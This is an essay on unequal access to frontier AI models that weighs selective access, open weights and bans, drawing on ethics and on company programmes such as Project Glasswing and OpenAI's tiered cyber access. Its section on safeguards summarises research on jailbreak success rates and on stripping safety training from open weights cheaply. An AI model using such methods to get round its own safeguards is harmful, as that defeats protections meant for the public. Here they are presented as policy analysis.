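# Unequal access to powerful AI models and the case for universal bans

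## Restricted models, open models and bans

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since April 2026, the companies that build these models have often offered the strongest ones to only some users, arguing that abilities useful to a security engineer or a biologist could also help someone break into computers or make a dangerous virus. This practice is called selective access. The two alternatives are equal access, where everyone may use the same model on the same terms, and a universal ban, where no one may have the model, including its developer and the state.

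People disagree about whether each of these arrangements is fair and whether it would last. Restricting a model to certain users may prevent harm even if it is unfair. A fair restriction may still collapse within months because another company publishes a model that is nearly as good.

### Hosted models and open weights

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* uses "frontier" to mean the most advanced systems available at a given time. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, so rules for frontier models cover only a few models at any moment. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* puts the number of models, agents and applications behind the frontier in the millions.

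A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run it. Most users of frontier models don't have the file. They have hosted access, which means they send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back. The developer can log these requests, filter them and close accounts. When the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that strength for 30 days to detect attacks that spread over many requests. Within days of the launch, it cut off every customer at once in response to a government order.

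When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor this use or take the weights back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes such releases as irreversible. Supporters of open weights accept this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

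A developer that hosts a model itself can keep the model's abilities scarce only until open models catch up, and estimates from 2026 differ on how far behind they are. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models, most of which are open, score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. In September Mozilla estimated the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These figures describe general capability, and the gap may be wider for the abilities that worry governments most. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says closed models still lead in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws.

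### Safeguards and dual use

A developer can also release a model but use safeguards to hold back some of its capabilities. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen what users ask. Fable 5's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, but only a small group of organisations may use it, so customers can have unequal access to the same weights.

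Safeguards on hosted models do fail. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be roughly 7% per attempt, which gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. On a hosted model, however, failed attempts leave a trace, and the developer can close the attacker's account. Anthropic's claims for Fable 5 rest partly on this. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats its safeguards generally, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods,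 and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can try to get around its refusals as often as they like, unobserved, and can also train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, collects experiments on removing safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples to do something similar. Llama 2 is now an old model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. Closed models can have the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from one through its developer's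 customisation service, though the developer could change or withdraw that service.

Dangerous requests often look like useful ones, which makes access to powerful models harder to manage. A dual-use capability serves both protection and attack, and the clearest case is finding flaws in software, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. In *Project Glasswing*, a page on its scheme for giving defenders early access, Anthropic explains that a model which can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities. If this is right, the skill comes with general progress in programming, so a developer cannot simply leave it out.

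The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, relays two examples from Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. In the first, Anthropic's researchers found a 27-year-old error in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. They told the maintainers, who repaired it, but a saboteur who found the same error could have used it to bring servers down. In the second, models were asked to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, since repaired, into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the increase is large enough to explain the alarm.

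Biological capabilities can also be used for good or harm. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Making this prediction is a step in designing gene therapies, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

A filter strict enough to stop attackers will often stop maintainers too, and loosening it to let maintainers through will also let in some attackers. Selective access tries to avoid this tradeoff by considering who is asking as well as what they ask.

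Developers had held models back before 2026. OpenAI, as RUSI recalls, released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. But the question became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic confined Mythos Preview in April to the partners of Project Glasswing. An executive order on early government access to new models followed in June, as did the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and an export directive that barred foreign nationals from both. In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who gets the newest models, though the version in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), quotes a White House official as saying that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The open letter on open weights followed the same month, and in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.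 *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November people inside both companies were debating whether to keep releasing frontier models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.

### Three positions

The case for selective access is mainly about time. If attackers will eventually have a comparable model, the people who maintain important software benefit from having it first, because they can use the head start to repair the flaws it finds. Willison, who was himself excluded, accepted this argument in April 2026. He thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once its safeguards were good enough. Until then, someone has to decide who gets access. RUSI finds reasonable arguments for graded access but thinks the difficulty is accountability,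 including who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what those excluded can do about it.

Supporters of equal access doubt that a small trusted circle can defend everyone else. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that a few closed models create a few points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The letter began with 25 organisations, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that 235 companies had signed by 2 August, including OpenAI. It asks for less than full equality, because it wants governments not to prohibit open weights but does not ask any company to publish its strongest model. Its signatories could also cite the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, which concluded in 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, that the evidence did not yet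 justify restrictions on open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor and act. Both sides have commercial interests, so these are not a reliable guide to who is right. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, while closed developers are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, as Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware.

Advocates of a universal ban treat the choice of users as secondary because they locate much of the danger in the system itself. They usually want to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The best-known text is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably.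 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition in the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, is permanent, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in Los Angeles Times, 2026).

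Someone can consistently favour open weights for ordinary models, selective access for Mythos 5 and a ban on anything much stronger. These positions conflict when applied to the same model, and the conflict grows as models approach whatever level of ability a ban would cover.

### Who is bound, and what is forbidden

One question about a ban is whom it binds: the public, foreigners, certain companies, the developer, the state, or all of them. Project Glasswing shut out the public and most companies. RUSI reports that the June directive covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By its terms, though, it left the company's American staff free to work with the models. The directive was therefore selective access based on nationality, although it may have felt like a ban to a customer in Paris.

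The other question is whether the rule forbids release, use or training. Release means giving others access to the model, either through a hosted service or as open weights. Use means running the model, which a developer can do in private. Training means creating the model. The table covers the case where everyone obeys the rule.

| Rule | What the developer may still do | Who has the model |
|---|---|---|
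| Do not publish the weights | Train it, use it, sell hosted access | The developer, and customers through its servers |
| Do not release it | Train it and use it internally | The developer alone |
| Do not use it | Train it and store the weights | No one may run it, but the developer holds the file |
| Do not build it | Nothing with this model | No one |

A ban on release produces the most unequal outcome in the table because only the developer has the model. It prevents misuse by customers, but the weights can still leak and the developer's own use can go wrong. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A ban on release alone therefore does not count as universal, even if it applies to every company in the world.

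A ban on training applies to everyone, so everyone loses the good the model would have done, such as repairing old software flaws or designing new drugs. It also has to apply before anyone can test what the model can do. If a dangerous skill emerges as a by-product of general ability, as Anthropic believes happened with cybersecurity, lawmakers cannot easily forbid that skill and permit the rest. They have to base the ban on some earlier sign of danger, which will sometimes be wrong.

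Under the Sanders-Casar bill, "No person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence, according to its sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. How far the ban would apply to government laboratories would depend on the legal meaning of "entity". A ban that exempted them would give the state selective access.

### Two kinds of equal access

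Equal access, too, can mean two things. The first is that everyone gets the same hosted model with the same safeguards. Anthropic would have provided this in June 2026 if it had launched Fable 5 without Mythos 5 and its own staff had worked under the same safeguards. The effects would still be uneven. An accountant would hardly notice the classifiers, while most of a biologist's professional questions would go to the weaker model. Everyone would also depend on the developer, which could change the terms or end the service.

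In the second version, everyone gets the same weights. No company can then cut anyone off, and each user decides which safeguards to keep. The biologist gets her answers, but so does the person the safeguards were meant to stop. Everyone has the same permission to use the model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware, so a university with its own data centre can do things with it that a village school cannot, unless someone hosts it for the school.

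Objections to open weights often don't apply to a hosted service for everyone, and vice versa. Releasing weights is irreversible, but this is no argument against a hosted service. A single company controls access to a hosted service, a problem that disappears once the weights are public. Some proposals try to combine the two approaches. The Manhattan Institute suggests that leading developers who want antitrust protection for cooperating on security should in return publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The public would then share one set of weights, and developers could keep their strongest models on their own servers.

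## What would make access a level playing field

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing. That same month, Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, asked for wider access. His speech to a symposium in Rome, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), began with William Gibson's remark that the future has arrived but is not very evenly distributed. *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he wanted to prevent misuse of the model, and also thought that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions."

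Most people would share both wishes, but they are hard to satisfy together, partly because a level playing field can mean several things and partly because more than one competition is under way.

### Equal rules, equal means, equal standing

Under equal rules, the developer or government publishes its criteria for access and admits anyone who meets them, so a bank in Frankfurt gets the model on the same conditions as a bank in New York. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House framework for reviewing frontier models that fell short of this standard because it was unpublished. Only big companies had read it, and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Even if the framework treats every company alike, only those that have read it can prepare for a review.

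Equal means is a stricter standard because it requires that everyone can actually use the capability. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that grant academics access to AI, found that they were generally clear about who could apply but often didn't specify who could authorise use by a research group, how long access would last or who would be responsible for people who joined later. A university with procurement contracts, security reviewers and someone in charge of AI can put an award to use routinely. At a university without these, the first researcher to win an award has to find or invent a procedure while the award is running out. In the request that the study followed, the official channel produced an automated ticket.

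Money has a similar effect. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) lists tiered prices and usage limits on subscriptions among the common ways to match demand to supply. With either, two customers who have the same permission to use a model can end up with very different amounts of use.

The third sense, equal standing, means that no one gains an advantage over a rival through access. In *Access to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dmtea (2020) worried that someone whom the AI companies had cut off might never again be competitive in the job market, and argued that everyone should have equal access at the same price. But at the same price, people with higher incomes can afford more access, and two job-seekers with the same model may still get very different results from it.

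Equal standing also differs from the other two because taking things away can create it. If neither job-seeker has the model, neither gains an advantage from it.

### Three contests

Whether access gives someone an unfair advantage depends on whom they are competing with. Three contests matter most: attackers against defenders, firms against each other, and the holders of the strongest models against everyone else.

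Few people want the contest between attackers and defenders to be level. Differential access gives defenders a capability before attackers get it, and its supporters would consider an even contest a failure. When firms compete for customers, though, most people think the better product should win. Nagel's two wishes therefore conflict. Keeping the model within a small group may help defenders, but it also gives a bank inside the group an advantage over a bank outside it, and that advantage may have little to do with how well either bank serves its customers.

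Publishing the model's weights would make the two banks' access more equal, but it would also give the model to anyone planning to rob them. A hosted model with the same safeguards for every customer avoids some of this danger and still treats the banks alike, but its developer may still keep a stronger version for its own staff.

That leaves the third contest as uneven as before. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* foresees a "two-tier arrangement", in which AI spreads through society while ownership of the most powerful systems stays concentrated at the top. The complaint is more about dependence than lost sales. When Anthropic cut off all its customers at once in June 2026, none of them fell behind another, but all were subject to the decisions of the same company and the same government.

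A universal ban would remove the advantage that the banned model gives in all three contests, but it would leave other advantages in place. The richer bank would still have more engineers, and the better attacker would still be more skilled.

### Two firms and one model

The effect of access depends on the kind of contest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Firms A and B each produce 100 units a month. A new model raises the output of any firm that uses it by 40%. Under selective access only A has the model, under equal access both have it, and under a ban neither does.

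Suppose first that the firms want the same contract, worth 50. The customer needs only 90 units and will choose whichever firm can produce more, or toss a coin if they tie, so the extra output is useful only for winning the contract. Now suppose instead that there is no contract and every unit is worth 1 to its buyer, however much the other firm produces.

| Arrangement | Output of A and B | Expected value of the contract to A and B | Total output when every unit is useful |
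|---|---|---|---|
| Selective access | 140 and 100 | 50 and 0 | 240 |
| Equal access | 140 and 140 | 25 and 25 | 280 |
| Universal ban | 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 200 |

In the contest for the contract, each firm has an even chance under either equal access or a ban, and the additional 80 units under equal access are of no use to anyone. When every unit is useful, the ban leaves 80 fewer units than equal access and 40 fewer than selective access.

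Equal access can even leave the firms worse off than a ban. If the model costs 10 to use, each firm can expect 15 from the contract when both buy the model and 25 when neither does. Yet each has a reason to buy it whatever the other does. If B abstains, A raises its expected gain from 25 to 40 by buying. If B buys, A gets 15 by buying too and nothing otherwise. Without a ban, both will therefore buy the model and expect 15 instead of 25. Part of the fee is a transfer to the developer, but the electricity and computing time are wasted. The title of Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) describes the result.

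Giving B a weaker model, as developers often do, also helps B only where output matters in itself. If B's version adds 20%, B produces 120 units to A's 140. B has gained 20 units but still loses the contract. A weaker public model can therefore be very useful to the people who use it without helping a firm that has to beat a rival with the stronger one.

### Positional goods

Shaharit's essay revisits the work of the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch never defined the term neatly, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from his text. Hirsch's positional economy includes anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or subject to crowding. On this reading, positional goods are scarce things whose supply hardly grows, such as old master paintings, land by the sea and leading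 jobs. Economic growth can give everyone a better washing machine, but not a top job. People then spend more and more on things that improve their chances of getting one, such as longer education, while the number of top jobs stays the same.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term differently. The abstract of their joint paper, posted in *More on Positional Goods* (Harry, 2004), defines a positional good as one whose absolute value to its possessor depends on how much of it that person has compared with others. For example, a law degree is worth less to its holder when everyone applying for the same job has one.

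This second definition fits AI models better. Unlike seaside land, access to a model is not in fixed supply. A developer with enough computing capacity can serve another customer without taking the model away from the first, and published weights can be copied at almost no cost. The contract in the example is a positional good in Hirsch's sense because there is only one. The model is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense when firms use it to compete for that contract.

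Few goods are purely positional or purely non-positional. Brighouse and Swift note that some have both kinds of value at once, and a frontier model clearly does. A law firm may use it to outargue the other side, but if the other side does the same, the two clients taken together gain nothing. A hospital that uses the same model to repair its servers is safer whether or not other hospitals have done so. Whether access to Mythos 5 is a positional good therefore depends on what it is used for.

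### Levelling down

Someone who objects to A's advantage can remove it by giving B the model or by taking it from A. If equality is what matters, why prefer one to the other?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked this in a 1991 lecture. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) considers the belief that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. This belief gives no reason to prefer a world where everyone is equally well off to one where everyone is equally badly off, since neither contains any inequality. It also gives no reason to choose between 140 each and 100 each for the two firms, so anyone who prefers a ban to equal access needs some other reason.

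Parfit also raised what he called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be in one way good, however it is done. Blinding the sighted would then be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for the blind. Many people find this absurd. Where output is valuable in itself, moving from selective access to a ban similarly removes an inequality without benefiting the worse-off party, since A loses 40 units and B stays at 100.

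An egalitarian can reply that levelling down is usually wrong all things considered, because equality is only one value among several. Parfit didn't think this met the objection, which is that levelling down isn't good in any way. Parfit (2012) argued that a moral theory should not only reach a sensible overall verdict but also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. However, *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

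Parfit described an easier solution, which is to hold that unequal treatment is unjust without holding that inequality is bad in itself. People who are worse off through no fault of their own can then demand the advantages that others enjoy, but not that others lose them. On this view, B may ask for the model but may not ask the developer to take it from A.

Levelling down can benefit someone when the good is positional. In the contest for the contract, taking the model from A raises B's expected gain from 0 to 25. Brighouse and Swift argued that levelling down a positional good can improve some people's absolute position, and that fair competition may also justify it. The philosopher Devon Cass says such arguments are attractive because they may give a reason for equality even to people who care only about helping the worst off or about everyone having enough. *Priority and Position* describes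 this line of thought as the strongest account of egalitarianism available.

Tyssedal thinks the claim about benefit is false as a general rule. He imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the order doesn't change who gets the jobs. Removing the gaps altogether forces employers to choose by something other than education, but there are still only three jobs, and the people who missed out before may miss out again.

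This is a good objection to the general rule. In practice, how much a ban helps the excluded firm, B, depends on how the customer chooses between the firms afterwards. If A and B both lose the model, the customer may choose the firm it has dealt with longest, and if that is A, the ban has done nothing for B. But if the customer tosses a coin, B's even chance is worth something. Tyssedal regards the mere possibility of doing better as too slight to count as a benefit in the case of jobs. That seems too strong here, because an even chance of 50 is what B would have had if neither firm had ever heard of the model.

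### Preventing harm is a different argument

So far, nobody outside the two firms has been affected. Most people who want to restrict frontier models worry about outsiders, such as patients in a hospital whose computers stop working.

In the version where every unit is useful, each firm's use of the model might also cause some expected harm to others, measured in the same units. The net benefit of admitting a firm is then 40 minus that harm. If the harm is 10 for each firm, equal access is best, with a net gain of 60. If it is 60 for each, a ban is best, since admitting either firm loses 20. If it is 10 for A and 60 for B, perhaps because B can't keep intruders out of its systems, admitting only A is best.

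Any of the three arrangements can be best, depending on the figures, and the calculation doesn't include the gap between A and B. If the world had only one firm, there would be no inequality to object to, but the argument from harm would be just as strong. A ban that prevents a catastrophe is therefore not levelling down for its own sake, because the people it spares are better off.

The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that harms simply add up and that a gain to a firm can offset an injury to a stranger, which many people would dispute. But it does clarify what each side has to show. Supporters of selective access must show that the harm varies with the user and that they can tell users apart. Supporters of a universal ban must show that the harm is high whoever holds the model, including the developer. If the harm is low for nearly everyone, a restriction mostly prevents useful work.

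### When unequal access is fair

Even if the harm does vary with the user, the people left out may still have a complaint about how someone decided who gets access. Parfit discusses the idea that equality is the default, so anyone who distributes goods needs a moral reason to give some people more than others. A company that picks its partners is answerable for the resulting inequality in a way that no one is when natural causes distribute goods unevenly.

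A developer might answer that it owns the model and owes nobody access. This resembles Robert Nozick's view, which Parfit cites, that most goods already belong to particular people and are not up for distribution. Parfit sets the objection aside, though it has some force for an ordinary product. It has less when the state decides who gets access, or when the developer defends its decision as a service to public safety and so invites the public to judge that decision.

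*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* goes much further and argues that selective restriction of AI lacks moral justification, because AI is becoming essential to education, work and health care. That is a good reason to demand a strong justification, but it doesn't rule one out. Medicines are essential too, and pharmacists restrict who can buy some of them.

Five tests help to tell a fair restriction from favouritism.

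1. *Relevant grounds.* Does the reason for excluding someone concern what they might do with the model, or how well they could protect it? *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies a standard of this kind. Anonymous use and open weights are acceptable for deliberately limited models, and only vetted organisations with vetted purposes may use those at the frontier. It also warns against locking down systems that pose little risk, so a restriction can fail because the model is too weak to warrant it. A record of poor security is a relevant ground. Nationality is at best a rough proxy for one, and the fact that an applicant competes with the developer has no bearing on safety unless someone can explain the connection.

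2. *Public reasons.* Can outsiders find out what the criteria are? In June 2026 John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, complained that the Trump administration had not explained how it decided who could use new models. "What factors are they using?" he asked, in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that published the exact patterns its filters look for would be helping people avoid them. It can still publish what an applicant must show.

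3. *Appeal.* Can someone whom the developer or government has refused get a decision from a person who did not make the original one, and soon enough to matter? dmtea imagined a journalist who criticises a government and wakes to find that a company has suspended her access for an unnamed violation. Without an appeal she can't tell a mistake from a punishment. Parfit points out that if all we want is to avoid partiality, an honest mistake gives us no reason to correct the result. A right of appeal makes sense only if applicants are owed the right answer as well as an unbiased process.

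4. *A time limit.* When does the restriction end, and who has to act to extend it? OpenAI told customers in June 2026 that its limited preview for trusted partners, which it had adopted at the White House's request, was a "short-term step" towards broader availability in the coming weeks, according to The National. This was a statement of intent, with no date attached. A stricter rule would let a restriction lapse unless someone gave fresh reasons for it. Developers rarely bind themselves in this way. The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading American laboratories do not open even their older models, and that those American open releases which do occur are one-off events around which nobody can plan. The defenders' head start also has a natural end, since there is little left to protect once attackers have a comparable model.

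5. *Benefit to those excluded.* Are the people without access better off than they would be under another arrangement? The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed what he called the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, so its use for a single product is an analogy.

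The result of the fifth test depends heavily on the alternative to selective access. If equal access also let criminals use the model and do 60 in damage to each firm, both firms would end up with 80, compared with 100 under a ban. Under selective access A has 140, and if it uses the model to repair software that B also relies on, saving B 10, B ends up with 110. B is then better off excluded than under either alternative. If the criminals did only 20 in damage, equal access would give each firm 120, which is more than B's 110 under selective access. Selective access would still be better for B than a ban, so a defender of the restriction could truthfully claim that B benefits. Rawls's standard is higher, because it requires that B could not do better under any workable arrangement.

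The least advantaged may be people who have never applied for access and depend on a small clinic with old computers, rather than a firm that lacks the model. Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so a society could not close desirable positions to some people just because the exclusion would benefit them. By similar reasoning, a restriction based on irrelevant grounds wrongs the people it excludes even if they benefit from it.

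## How companies give some users more than others

A company that restricts a powerful model tests it, judges whether the results cross a danger threshold, and then either withholds the model or releases it with more safeguards. To give some users more access than others, the company also has to vet applicants, assign each one to a tier, and monitor what they do. Later it may widen access or withdraw it. Applicants take part only in the middle of this process, and companies often change the terms.

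Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes these programmes as a new centre of power. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on which models they can get.

### Differential access

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements, such as hosted access, that let a developer block harmful uses of an AI system while allowing useful ones. The idea explains how a company can restrict a model, but not which users should get which kinds of access.

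In *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee and colleagues propose differential access for cybersecurity, which they divide into three approaches. For lower-risk capabilities, a developer should *promote access* by opening them to everyone and encouraging important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, it should *manage access* by controlling distribution and giving priority to certain defenders. For higher-risk capabilities, it should *deny by default* and admit only selected defenders.

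A developer chooses between these approaches by looking first at what the model can do, since the approaches become more restrictive as capabilities grow. It then considers the defenders, including their role and how mature their security is, and finally the practical details of delivery. Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because they need to prepare for when attackers have a similar model.

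A single frontier model can spot common programming mistakes, confirm that a reported flaw is real, and write a complete working attack, so its developer has to decide who can use each ability. The developer might promote access to the first, manage access to the second and deny access to the third by default. It also has to decide where medium risk ends and high risk begins, and two careful companies could draw that line in different places.

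### Testing the model and deciding what to do with it

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, include two levels called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company placed both GPT-5.6 Sol and a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, at High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks. The specialised version did better than Sol on some of those tasks, but OpenAI, which wrote the framework and ran the tests, judged that the improvement fell short of Critical.

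OpenAI doesn't always withhold a model that crosses the threshold. In August 2026 it delayed its next model, Astra, after the model showed critical hacking abilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical but still released both. TecAdmin (2026) reports that they came with tighter safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate security research.

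Anthropic also had to weigh a model's abilities against the quality of its safeguards. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The two announcements are consistent because Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards prevented misuse imprecisely, by blocking dual-use security work in general, including much of what defenders do.

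Applicants can read the published test results but can't dispute them through the application process. The results are also hard to compare. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on the CyScenarioBench test of 76.3% for Anthropic's model of that name and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. CyberScoop lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA among them. They used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones.

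On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

Anthropic chose the partners by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations use, so a clinic outside Glasswing may benefit if its supplier takes part. Potential harm is a relevant reason to choose one organisation over another. Anthropic stated this criterion publicly but, according to SecurityWeek, didn't publish the list of new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites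 a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

Anthropic didn't think Glasswing's 200 partners were enough. It expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Glasswing therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Although a company can choose 200 partners by discussion, it would need an application form and published rules to admit 200,000.

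### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it moved the Glasswing partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. It has released its strongest models in pairs since then. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, as the first pair did. The same is true of the 5.2 versions, which followed on 9 November. Both 5.2 versions cost $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output, so customers who pass a check get Mythos's additional abilities at no extra charge.

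How much a Fable user loses compared with a Mythos user depends on the subject. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss can be much greater in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications still send flagged security questions to Claude Opus 4.8, but flagged biology questions now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. After loosening the biology safeguards on the first Fable, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model.

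Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for each field. Life scientists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. A penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, can have the cybersecurity safeguards reduced, but her questions about biological viruses are still filtered like anyone else's.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model their own instructions. In August Anthropic added a more limited form of access through Claude Security, a product that scans code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs from Mythos 5 but can't ask it to write an attack. Someone with stolen code could presumably still learn where its flaws are, so the product also relies on a rule that customers scan only code they own.

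### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme of the same name that offered three levels of access when GPT-5.5 was its main model. Everyone got the ordinary model, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and some specialists got GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

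The two tiers loosen different safeguards. In ordinary use, filters outside the model screen security requests, and the model can refuse them itself. When OpenAI introduced Blue, it removed the outside filters but kept the model's own refusals. Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them in ordinary use and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, responded to 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference to this kind of work, though it may well help with the routine defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends it. The test was OpenAI's own, and it measured how often a model responded, not how well it did the job.

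Moving from Blue to Red mostly gives customers permission to do more. Red's advantage in skill was much less clear. Its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one test, but on a harder one the ordinary model with Blue did best under the standard limits. In two further tests, the models had to find flaws in software and report them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the test that involved previously unknown flaws and worse on the other. OpenAI attributed the worse result to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

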